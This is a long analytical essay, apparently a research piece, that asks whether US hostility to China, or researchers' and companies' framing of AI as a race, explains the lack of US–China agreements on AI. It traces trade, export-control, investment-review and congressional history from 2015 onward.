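# Hostility to China in Washington and the Prospects for US–China Agreements on AI

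## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and are rivals in trade, military power and over the future of Taiwan. Scientists have urged the two governments to work together to identify and reduce AI's dangers. By November 2026 the governments had opened a dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on AI that the other could check.

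Many critics blame this thin record on people in the AI field who described AI as a race in which the United States must reach advanced AI before China does. This framing drew warnings early. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, examined the danger that it would tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that it deepens mistrust when the two countries most need to cooperate.

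A rival account holds that the critics blame the wrong cause. On this account, Washington abandoned engagement, its policy of widening trade, exchange and diplomacy with China in the hope of moderating it, in the second half of the 2010s, before many people there listened to AI researchers. The hawkishness that followed, meaning support for confronting or restricting Beijing and suspicion of talks or joint projects with it, was enough by itself to prevent agreements on AI, so what researchers said about a race changed little.

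The account makes three claims that need separate evidence: hawkishness came before the researchers' framing, the hawkishness was enough to prevent agreements, and the framing added little.

### Coming first and being enough

Timing is the easiest of these to check, because laws, votes and speeches are dated. In *Why Polarization Won't Stop Washington's New Bipartisan Consensus on China*, Carothers and Sun counted bills on China and senators' tweets about it from 2013 to 2023 and placed the turn toward hostility in 2017 and 2018. The senators were reacting to reports of stolen American technology, the mass detentions in Xinjiang and China's first overseas naval base, among other things. Warnings from AI researchers are not among the causes Carothers and Sun list.

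The race framing is nearly as old, though. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also starts in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and American defence and technology circles became alarmed. The version about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, came later. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes how a general worry about misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a worry about China reaching AGI first. Hawkishness clearly preceded the AGI version of the race, but it developed alongside looser talk of an AI race.

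Even an exact date for Congress's turn against China would do little to show that hawkishness was the cause. A cause must precede its effect, so getting the order wrong rules an explanation out, but getting it right doesn't prove it. Scholars who trace causes through a single case call this a hoop test, and BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, uses timing as its example. Hawkishness would fail the test if Congress had turned on China only after the AI laboratories began talking about a race. It passes, but so would any other event of 2017 proposed as the cause.

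The claim that hawkishness is sufficient to block an agreement is stronger, because it requires that hawkishness alone would have stopped an agreement that a president wanted. Yet the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, credits the Biden administration with restoring strategic communications with Beijing, resuming contacts between the two militaries and winning renewed Chinese help against fentanyl, all while openly competing with China. None of that was an agreement on AI, and help against a deadly drug is surely easier to defend in Congress than shared rules for a technology in which many members want to beat China. But it does show that an administration can compete and talk at the same time.

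Hawkishness and the researchers' race framing could also each have been enough to prevent an agreement on AI. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it means that removing only one of the causes would not change the outcome. For example, a family may want to drive to the coast when the car's battery is flat and a flood has closed the only road. Replacing the battery would not get them there unless the road also reopened, and reopening the road would not help without a working battery. If the failure to agree on AI was overdetermined, ending hawkishness in Congress or talking every researcher out of the race framing would not have been enough on its own to produce an agreement.

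A related case, which philosophers call pre-emption, matters more for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins aiming at a dictator. One fires, and the other, seeing this, holds back. The dictator would have died either way, but only the assassin who fired killed him. Similarly, officials in Washington with a background in AI research may have been the ones who cut China off from advanced chips, even if hawks in Congress would have done something similar a little later. If so, the fact that restrictions were coming anyway excuses those officials less than it seems to. It is also possible that neither cause was enough alone, and that hawkishness made Washington willing to restrict China while researchers identified the target.

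To measure the effect of researchers' talk of a race, we have to imagine Washington without it. The philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory keeps the past as it was until just before the imagined change. So the trade war, Xinjiang and Taiwan stay, only the talk of a race goes, and the question is how much likelier an agreement becomes. Lewis later restated his theory in terms of chances, which allows for a partial effect.

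Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, explains why it is hard to measure how much ideas influence policy. Politicians have reason to justify self-interested choices on principle, beliefs can't be observed directly, and those who hand out power pick people who already agree with them. The last problem applies here. If a president who wants to contain China hires advisers who believe in a race to AGI, their ideas and his wishes favor the same policy, and nobody can tell from the policy alone which of them produced it. Jacobs recommends looking well beyond the meeting where officials made the decision, at the movement of people between institutions over the years and at the content of the policy itself.

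### Four levels of agreement

"Agreement" covers very different things, and a cause may block one of them and leave another alone.

- Official talks commit governments to meet and exchange views. Washington and Beijing announced a standing dialogue of this kind in September 2026.
- An incident channel gives officials a line for warning or questioning each other when an AI system does something dangerous. The September announcement included one.
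- A joint statement of principle sets out a rule without any means of checking it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an example on 20 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
- Verified limits would restrict what each side builds or deploys and let the other side check. The two governments have announced nothing of this sort.

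The lower levels are modest. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' September texts and shows that the American one uses "super intelligence" (SI), the name President Trump prefers, where the Chinese one uses "AI". But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House maintained both leaders had agreed on the American term. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for the incident line before it began.

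Each level faces different obstacles. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, while a political commitment, a promise between governments that is not legally binding, needs no vote in Congress. Hawkish senators could therefore block a treaty on verified limits but could not stop a president from opening talks.

An incident channel can also fail because the US government doesn't know about the incident. No federal law requires American AI companies to report dangerous incidents to the government, and bills that would change this have stalled in Congress, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Hawkishness does not obviously explain that gap, but framing AI as a race with China might, because companies have used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against domestic safety rules.

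Limits on AI would be technically difficult to verify even if the US and China were on friendly terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

The claim that hawkishness was sufficient to prevent agreement has to specify the level of agreement. Talks and an incident channel now exist, at least on paper, so for those the claim could be true only of earlier years. For verified limits the claim remains open, but there are other obstacles to those besides hawkishness.

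### Who decides in Washington

The president conducts diplomacy. The White House National Security Council advises him and coordinates the departments that carry out his decisions.

The Commerce Department runs export controls, which require a licence, often refused, to sell listed goods such as advanced chips abroad. In AI, they mainly cover compute, the specialised chips and computing power that companies need to train and run large models, but the department can also control the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 it applied controls to two models made by the American AI company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, and it lifted the ban on 30 June, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group. Congress did not vote on either step.

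The executive branch is not always united. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026) describes Xi hugging Trump at Shenzhen airport in November 2026, days after Washington tightened its curbs on technology for China. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the curbs, sat beside Trump at the talks.

Congress writes the laws that give the departments their powers, approves their budgets and questions their officials in committee. Members of both parties also use the race framing. ArcaMax reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a January hearing that the Trump administration was "ceding our advantages in the AI race" by letting some chips go to China.

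AI governance institutes study how states should handle the technology. They give officials ideas, and some of their staff go on to work in government. The two mentioned most often are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the RAND Corporation. Both took money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder.

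AI companies lobby everyone on this list, though for different things. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which designs the chips, calls the controls misguided. Both present their preferred policy as the way for America to stay ahead.

### Three stories about danger

An AI threat narrative is any public story that presents a rival state with AI, people who misuse AI, or AI itself as a grave danger. Critics of "AI hype" often treat these stories as one, but each kind encourages different policies.

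In the race framing, China is the danger. The strongest form of this framing rests on "decisive strategic advantage", the idea that whoever builds AGI first gains a permanent lead. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts that such a lead would last, because America's nuclear monopoly held for only four years and he expects any advantage in software to be temporary. The framing can also do harm in China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Government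 officials wrote the plan, however, so the episode is evidence against the framing more than against researchers.

Stories about AI misuse centre on hackers and terrorists. Graylin considers them a bigger and more certain threat than a Chinese lead in AI, and one the two countries share, because terrorists do not fear reprisals as governments do. But Triolo's history shows that concern about misuse can turn into concern about one particular misuser.

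The third narrative, in which people lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than themselves, favors agreement. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Internet Governance Project observes that the loss-of-control narrative directly conflicts with the race framing, and that many of the leading players want to believe both.

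The charge against researchers is therefore strongest where they used the race framing and weak where they warned of losing control. But both arguments assume that AI may soon become overwhelmingly powerful, and an official who accepts that premise from a safety researcher may still conclude that America should build such AI first.

### Three groups called "AI researchers"

The term "AI researchers" usually groups together people with different jobs and very different access to power. Technical scientists build and study the systems. AI governance researchers at institutes write about policy, and some move into government. Heads of AI laboratories, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, run companies with a direct stake in what governments decide. A few people belong to more than one group. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in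 2024 urging America to outbuild China and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests largely in energy companies, chips and data centres.

Members of each group also disagree with one another. Reporters later linked Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, among others, to the 2022 chip controls. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also works on AI governance, has opposed the race framing since 2018. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that in March 2026, while official cooperation was stalled, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, a US-based group, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare rules for advanced AI. The claim that researchers added little is most plausible for the technical scientists and least plausible for the governance researchers who took jobs in the White House.

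### Four positions

There are four competing explanations for the lack of US–China agreements on AI, and they partly overlap. For example, hawkishness may have come first, and researchers may still have given it a direction.

- Hawkishness left little room for agreement whatever researchers said, and in the words of a *Foreign Policy* article copied on the website Personal Learnings, AI merely let hawks "tell the story they've been telling all along".
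- Technology companies, and officials close to them, built the race story because it brought contracts, investment and lighter regulation.
- Governance researchers and laboratory heads took a hawkishness that already existed and turned it toward advanced chips.
- Presidents can reach at least modest agreements with Beijing over the objections of Congress, so their own choices explain more than the mood in Washington does.

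## The case that hostility to Beijing came first

People who think hostility left little room for an agreement on AI point to the order of events. Before the heads of AI laboratories began telling Congress about a race with China, Washington had fought a trade war, blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei, passed sanctions over Hong Kong and Xinjiang and decided that engagement had been a mistake. An official who proposed AI talks in those years would have struggled to win support even if nobody had ever called AI a race, because many in Congress regarded the Chinese government as guilty of theft and persecution.

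People who hold this view also point out that the aim of countering China stayed the same when the presidency changed hands. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs after Washington and Beijing released AI plans in July 2025, Emmie Hine notes that Joe Biden's AI policy rested on countering China through export controls, and that Donald Trump kept that aim while dropping much of the rest. She thinks the two countries' disputes are probably too entrenched for them to govern AI together. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018) goes further, contending that a dramatic shift was coming whoever won the 2016 election, because the hopes behind engagement had long been at odds with daily experience.

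### From Made in China 2025 to the tariffs

The quarrel began over industrial policy. In May 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, a plan to become the world's leading manufacturing power by 2049, with priority for information technology, robotics, aircraft, ships and medicines. Brown and Singh (2018), in *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a report for the Pentagon's innovation unit, describe the method as import substitution, in which Beijing would use subsidies, cheap capital and a protected home market to build national champions that could replace foreign suppliers and then compete with them abroad. For semiconductors alone they cite $150 billion of public and state-influenced money over ten years. American companies had complained for years about theft and closed markets, and now there was a published schedule for pushing them out of industries they led.

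The Obama administration's response was narrow. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, stopped a series of Chinese attempts to buy makers of advanced chips.

In December 2017 the Trump administration published its National Security Strategy, the document in which an administration sets out its foreign and defence policy. *The Trump Administration's New National Security Strategy* (Erickson, 2017) collects the passages on China, in which the White House accused Beijing of trying to erode American security and prosperity, stealing intellectual property and building military outposts in the South China Sea that endangered trade. The White House also rejected the reasoning behind engagement, writing that "[f]or the most part, this premise turned out to be false" (quoted in Brookings' *Was pre-Trump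 U.S. policy towards China based on false premises?*).

At the time, Jost's *The New Pessimism of U.S. Strategy towards China* (2017) called the change a tectonic shift. *Trump's NSS takes a harder line on China* (2017), a comment published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that every president since Nixon had held the assumption the White House was now discarding.

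The break was less sharp than those reactions suggest. The White House wrote in the same document that the United States "seeks to continue to cooperate with China". BusinessWorld's *Trump 'America First' national security strategy sees China, Russia as US rivals* reports that Trump left out the phrase "strategic competitor" when he presented the strategy, although his officials had said the day before that he would apply it to China.

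Trade policy followed within weeks. *The End of Engagement* (McCourt 2020) dates the trade war from January 2018, when Trump imposed tariffs on imported solar panels and washing machines. That same month the US Trade Representative, who runs American trade policy, declared that Washington had "erred in supporting China's entry" into the World Trade Organization. In March his office published the findings of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president retaliate against unfair foreign practices. The investigators accused China of forcing American firms to hand over technology as a condition of entering its market, imposing unfair licensing terms, directing investors to buy American technology companies and stealing trade secrets by hacking. Tariffs of 25 percent on $34 billion of Chinese goods took effect in July, and by late September tariffs covered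 $250 billion. The administration chose its first targets from the industries that Made in China 2025 was meant to promote.

### ZTE, Huawei, Hong Kong and Xinjiang

In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American firms from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and soon halted its main operations. Trump then announced that he was working with Xi to get the company back into business. In June the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill with a clause restoring the ban, but negotiators dropped the clause from the final text. The department lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty.

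Huawei got no such rescue. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made with American tools.

Congress took a more direct role on human rights. After mass protests in Hong Kong, it passed a law in November 2019 that allowed sanctions on officials who undermined the city's freedoms and required the State Department to report every year on whether the city still deserved separate trade treatment. In 2020 it passed a law on sanctions for the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. A law passed in 2021 presumes that goods from Xinjiang are made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise.

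Congressional records give the following counts for these and other main measures.

| Measure | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent normal trade relations with China, 2000 (for comparison) | 237–197 | 83–15 |
| Wider review of foreign investment, as a separate bill, June 2018 | 400–2 | no separate vote |
| Defence act for fiscal 2019, which absorbed that bill, August 2018 | 359–54 | 87–10 |
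| Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act, November 2019 | 417–1 | unanimous consent |
| Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act, May 2020 | 413–1 | unanimous consent |
| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, December 2021 | 428–1 on its own first version | unanimous consent |
| CHIPS and Science Act, July 2022 | 243–187 | 64–33 |
| House Select Committee on China, January 2023 | 365–65 | not applicable |

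Unanimous consent means that no senator objected, so there are no individual votes to count. The vote on the defence act is a poor measure of feeling about China, because the act also authorised more than $700 billion of military spending that most members would have supported anyway. The separate vote on foreign investment is a better measure. Support also drops sharply when a measure costs money. The CHIPS and Science Act gave about $52 billion to chip production and research in the United States, and companies taking grants had to limit their expansion in China. Many Republicans opposed it as a handout. Even at the height of engagement, though, 197 members of the House voted against permanent trade relations with China, so engagement never had the near-unanimous support that the laws against Beijing won twenty years later.

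AI was part of the Xinjiang dispute from early on. In October 2019 Commerce put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in the repression there, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, three of China's best-known AI companies. The department objected to their sales of face and voice recognition tools to the police. The National Security Strategy had made a similar objection two years earlier. The only mention of AI in the passages that Erickson collected is the White House's statement that China uses it to rate its citizens' loyalty.

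### Taiwan, the balloon and the select committee

The worst break in contact between the two governments was over Taiwan. Beijing claims the island and objects to any official dealings with it. In 2018 Congress passed the Taiwan Travel Act, which encouraged visits by senior officials, without a recorded vote against it. In March 2020 the House voted 415 to 0 for a law supporting Taiwan's ties with other countries.

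Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taipei on 2 and 3 August 2022. China held large military exercises around the island and on 5 August announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled calls between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and military meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal migrants. The two governments had no official talks on AI at the time.

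The climate talks resumed after Biden met Xi in Bali that November. Military contacts at a senior level took until November 2023.

In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing because of a Chinese surveillance balloon over the United States. The House voted 419 to 0 to condemn the balloon. Blinken made the trip in June.

A month before the balloon, the House created its Select Committee on the Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. All 65 votes against came from Democrats, and 146 Democrats voted for it. Several of the opponents said they feared the committee would encourage prejudice against Asian Americans, an objection that doesn't imply support for closer relations with Beijing. The committee can hold hearings and issue reports but can't write laws, so its power comes from publicity and from questioning officials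 and companies.

### Had engagement failed?

Two Democrats made the argument that gave this turn its intellectual backing. Kurt Campbell had been the State Department's senior official for East Asia under Obama, and Ely Ratner had advised Biden when he was vice president. In *The China Reckoning*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Campbell and Ratner (2018) argued that American policymakers of both parties had overrated their power to shape China. Policymakers had hoped that trade would open China's economy and then its politics, that American military power would discourage Beijing from challenging the United States in Asia, and that membership of international bodies would give China a stake in the existing order. Campbell and Ratner found that each hope had been disappointed, and that the state had gained strength in the economy while Xi tightened political control.

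Their remedy was milder than their diagnosis. They advised Washington to stop trying to transform China, but they did not want it to isolate or weaken the country. Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of relations with the United States, replied in *Did America Get China Wrong?* (2018) that their advice to focus on American power and hold more realistic expectations was worth taking seriously. Ratner later told an interviewer for War on the Rocks' *Jaw-Jaw* that Washington's views had changed because the gap between what people had expected of China and what they saw, at home and abroad, had grown so large. He did not cite AI as a reason.

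The fullest scholarly answer to critics of engagement is *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019), by the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. Johnston divides the critics' position into two factual claims and a counterfactual. The factual claims are that engagement aimed to make China support an American-led liberal order and that it aimed to make China democratic. The counterfactual, which critics mostly leave unstated, is that the United States would be better off today if it had never tried engagement.

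Johnston disputes the claim about the liberal order, arguing that no single order exists for China to support or reject. He sees separate sets of rules for areas such as territory, trade, arms control and human rights, and says China strongly supports some and opposes others. He scores the policy by a list that Bill Clinton gave in 1997, which covered security partnerships, trade, arms control, joint action against terrorism and crime, the environment and human rights. By his count, China supported the rules more in 2019 than in 1997 in every area except human rights. His evidence on trade is more mixed. On the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) index of barriers to trade in services, China's barriers fell in 8 sectors between 2014 and 2018, rose in 10 and stayed level in 4, although most of the rises were minor.

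Johnston quotes the officials' own statements about democracy. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's Secretary of State, told senators in 1997 that political progress in China would be gradual and was "by no means inevitable". Samuel Berger, the National Security Adviser, said that trade alone was not an adequate human rights policy. Johnston says these officials did predict a more liberal Chinese society, and surveys of young, educated and well-travelled Chinese suggest that they were partly right.

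This part of Johnston's reply is weaker than the rest, because politicians selling a trade deal do not always speak as carefully as their briefing papers are written. Asked in early 1997 about the spread of liberty in China, Clinton compared it to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston reads him as predicting pressure on the regime, not its collapse. But many members of Congress who voted on trade in 2000 could reasonably have taken such remarks as a promise that liberty would spread in China.

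It is harder for either side to establish what would have happened without engagement. Critics imagine an America that started containing China twenty years earlier, while Johnston imagines a poorer, angrier and heavily armed China that helped North Korea and Iran with their nuclear programmes and had nothing to lose from a fight. Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, asks the same question about thirty years of decisions in *What Went Wrong?* (2020). *Perhaps No One Lost China* (Cato Unbound, 2018) questions whether engagement was doomed from the start.

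What Washington came to believe matters more for AI than whether the belief was fair. Campbell and Ratner both took senior posts on China under Biden and brought with them the idea that engagement had failed. Jacobs recommends following this kind of movement between institutions. Johnston warned that a caricature of past engagement "risks narrowing the imaginable range of cooperation". That is the most direct statement in this debate of how hostility could stop an AI agreement without anyone voting against one, because officials would not think of proposing it. But Johnston also said it was hard to tell how much the caricature had affected day-to-day dealings between the two governments.

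### How AI entered the dispute

AI came into China policy between 2016 and 2018, and officials gave their reasons at the time. They could have feared that China would obtain American technology, or they could have feared what very advanced AI, or a country that built it first, might do. Someone worried about technology transfer wants to screen investors, students and exports, and treats AI as one technology among many, while someone worried about advanced AI has a reason to single it out.

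The earliest official texts were mild. The Obama administration issued three reports on AI in 2016. In one of them, a research plan, it noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and used the comparison to argue for more research funding.

The sharper concern began with Chinese investment in American start-ups. Michael Brown, a former chief executive of the security software company Symantec, and Pavneet Singh wrote a Pentagon report on it in early 2017, which circulated inside the government for a year before publication. They found that Chinese investors had taken part in 10 to 16 percent of American venture deals between 2015 and 2017, putting money into AI, self-driving vehicles, virtual reality, robotics and blockchain. The Pentagon wanted many of the same technologies for its weapons, and Brown and Singh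 argued that the United States could lose its military lead if China had access to them at the same time.

They then explained why existing law could not stop this. CFIUS reviewed a deal only if the foreign buyer gained control of the company, so minority stakes, joint ventures and purchases of a bankrupt firm's assets escaped review. Export controls covered products, which a start-up might not have yet. The government also had no agreed list of technologies to protect. These rules were poorly suited to AI, because small private companies were developing much of it, largely as software, for both civilian and military uses.

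Others doubted the report's evidence. MacroPolo's *Does Chinese Venture Capital in Silicon Valley Threaten US Tech Advantage?* (2018) accepts that China had a large programme for acquiring foreign technology but finds almost no evidence in the report that venture investors were part of it. The report's dollar totals counted all the money in any funding round with a Chinese participant, so Chinese investors probably supplied only a fraction of the total. Hax, one of the report's two main examples, was a hardware start-up training programme founded by Europeans and financed by an American-led fund.

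The report shaped the law despite its weak evidence. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, cited it as an inspiration for his bill to widen CFIUS's powers. In June 2017, one of his aides described AI in Reuters' *U.S. May Restrict Chinese Investment in Silicon Valley AI* (2017) as "one of many leading-edge technologies that China seeks", with possible military uses, and said that export controls had not yet caught up. Beijing published its national AI plan five weeks later, so the plan can't have prompted Cornyn's initial concern about AI.

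The plan did make the competition over AI more serious. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and aims for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It tells officials to share results between civilian and military research. It also admits that China lagged in basic theory and high-end chips, and asks for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". American readers could have seen the plan as a rival's timetable or as an opening for talks on safety, but the timetable got far more attention in Washington.

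Think tanks now began to write about AI as a military contest. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, examined how the Chinese armed forces planned to use AI, a month before the National Security Strategy came out. She also quoted Vladimir Putin's September 2017 remark that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Kania (2018) told the House Intelligence Committee in July that Chinese AI start-ups had received nearly half of the world's funding for such companies in 2017. She was a think-tank researcher writing about the competition in AI itself, so the claim that researchers had no part in these years is too strong.

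### What Congress and Commerce wrote

Congress acted on these worries in the defence act that Trump signed in August 2018. The act included the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), a section that set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which grew out of Cornyn's bill.

FIRRMA let CFIUS examine some foreign investments that gave the investor no control, if the American company worked on "critical technologies". ECRA told the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security and to control their export. Jones Day's *The Emerging List of "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2018) explains that any technology added to the export list also counts as a critical technology under FIRRMA. A single decision by Commerce could therefore restrict both sales of a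 technology to China and foreign investment in the start-up that makes it.

Commerce asked for public comment on the list that November, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). The notice proposed 14 broad categories. Biotechnology came first and AI second, followed by others including microprocessors, quantum computing, logistics, 3D printing, robotics and hypersonic flight. The notice gave eleven examples of AI, from speech recognition to planning software, and the last was "AI chipsets". Commerce justified controls by citing possible uses in weapons, spying or terrorism and the prospect of a military or intelligence advantage. Commerce also had to consider how much controls would slow the development of the same technologies in the United States.

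The notice never mentions China, but it says that Commerce must require a licence for any listed technology going to a country under an American arms embargo. China has been under one since the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Orrick's *Initiative to Designate Emerging and Foundational Technologies* (2018) therefore advised clients that the exercise focused particularly on China, and noted that the government had not yet designated any technologies.

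Congress gave the AI commission broader instructions. The commission was to study American competitiveness, foreign investment in AI, research and education, ethics, and the risk that military uses of AI could escalate a conflict. The last item comes closest to a warning about AI itself, and it concerns military uses like those Kania described. The commission's files, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained through a freedom of information request, include Campbell and Ratner's article and the replies to it in *Foreign Affairs*. It is unclear from the files how much weight anyone gave these pieces, but the argument about engagement had reached the commission that would write the government's main AI recommendations in 2021.

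In these texts, Brown and Singh, Cornyn's aide, those who drafted the investment and export laws, and the Commerce officials all treated AI as a valuable technology that China might acquire from the United States. From 2017, analysts also feared its use in war. None of them justified a restriction by the risk that AI would escape human control or that whoever reached AGI first would gain a permanent lead.

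The concern with technology transfer also spread to the AI institutes. One of the sources Brown and Singh cite most often is a 2013 book on Chinese industrial espionage by William Hannas and two co-authors. By 2019 Hannas was at CSET, the Georgetown centre, where he and Chang wrote that most of the practices that brought AI-related technology to China were legal and that many went unmonitored. Singh made the same complaint about extracted technology in *Compete, Contest and Collaborate* (Manuel, Singh and Paine, 2019), but there it appears under a subtitle about how to win "the technology race with China".

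### How much the dates prove

The order of events supports the case less well than its proponents suggest. If Washington's turn began with the reaction to Made in China 2025, talk of an AI race followed within about two years. If it began with the National Security Strategy, the talk came first. In February 2017 the *New York Times* had published an article about China gaining in an "artificial intelligence arms race". Brown and Singh's report, which helped to produce the 2018 law, cites the article in stating that the race was close. It also cites the article for a warning by Andrew Ng, one of the best-known AI scientists and then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, that the United States might be too self-confident to see how fast China was moving.

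Ng's remark supports one sentence in a long report mainly about theft, investment and supply chains, and the argument would be the same without it. By February 2019, though, there was evidently plenty of American commentary on Chinese AI, and CNAS (2019) argued that most of it was far from the facts.

The gap is much wider for the AGI version of the race, which Triolo places after 2021. The tariffs, the Huawei ban and the Hong Kong and Xinjiang laws were all in force by then, so critics who blame the laboratories for Washington's hostility to China have the order wrong.

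The dates also explain why AI was on Washington's list better than they explain why it later moved to the top. The first control aimed specifically at AI under the 2018 law came in January 2020 and covered software that analyses satellite images automatically. It was much narrower than the chip controls of October 2022, which tried to hold back China's most advanced AI as a whole. A general wish to stop technology transfer could have led to controls on any of the 14 categories, so it does not by itself explain the focus on AI.

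A more serious weakness of the list of hostile laws as evidence about talks is that none of the laws in the table forbids the president to negotiate with Beijing, on AI or anything else. Trump signed a trade deal with China in January 2020, seven weeks after he signed the Hong Kong law, and American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, sixteen months after the House set up its select committee. Better evidence for the case would be an administration that wanted an AI agreement but gave it up for fear of Congress. The chronology to 2023 contains no example that clear. The closest is Blinken's visit, which was postponed by about four months.

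The hawks also were not sure in 2019 that they had won. MacroPolo (2019) reports that Trump administration officials were still "trying to create an intellectually persuasive argument" that would hold both parties to a tougher line on China. They would have had little need for one if hostility had been as settled by then as the case requires. An administration looking for such arguments had reason to welcome a story about AI, whether it came from a general, a chief executive or a researcher.

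## The case that technology companies and officials built the race story

Some critics say technology companies made up the most alarming part of their story about a race with China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and would use it to gain lasting dominance. In a line that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

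He doesn't dismiss the theory behind the race. In its strong form, the theory assumes, among other things, that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him as saying that such a turning point is plausible. But he considers the idea that China is running this race a fiction.

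In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh published *When the Chips Are Down* with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They trace how technology companies used the threat of China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu set out much of the evidence in Transformer, which Hashim edits. Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder. As Liu's article discloses, it also supports the Tarbell Center, where she is a resident journalist. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million. Liu names CSET and RAND, two more of its grantees, among the institutions that seem to have shaped Biden's policy, but she gives them much less space than the companies.

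### What companies said and what they wanted

Sam Altman made one of the earliest known pitches. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The episode is good evidence that the head of a laboratory was willing to use China to ask for money five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though it is weak evidence that the tactic worked, given that official's conclusion.

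Mark Zuckerberg used China to argue against regulation when he testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that if Congress restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, the United States would fall behind competitors with different rules. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government, so he was probably being opportunistic. But senators already saw Chinese technology companies as a threat when he testified, and the Commerce Department banned sales to ZTE that same month.

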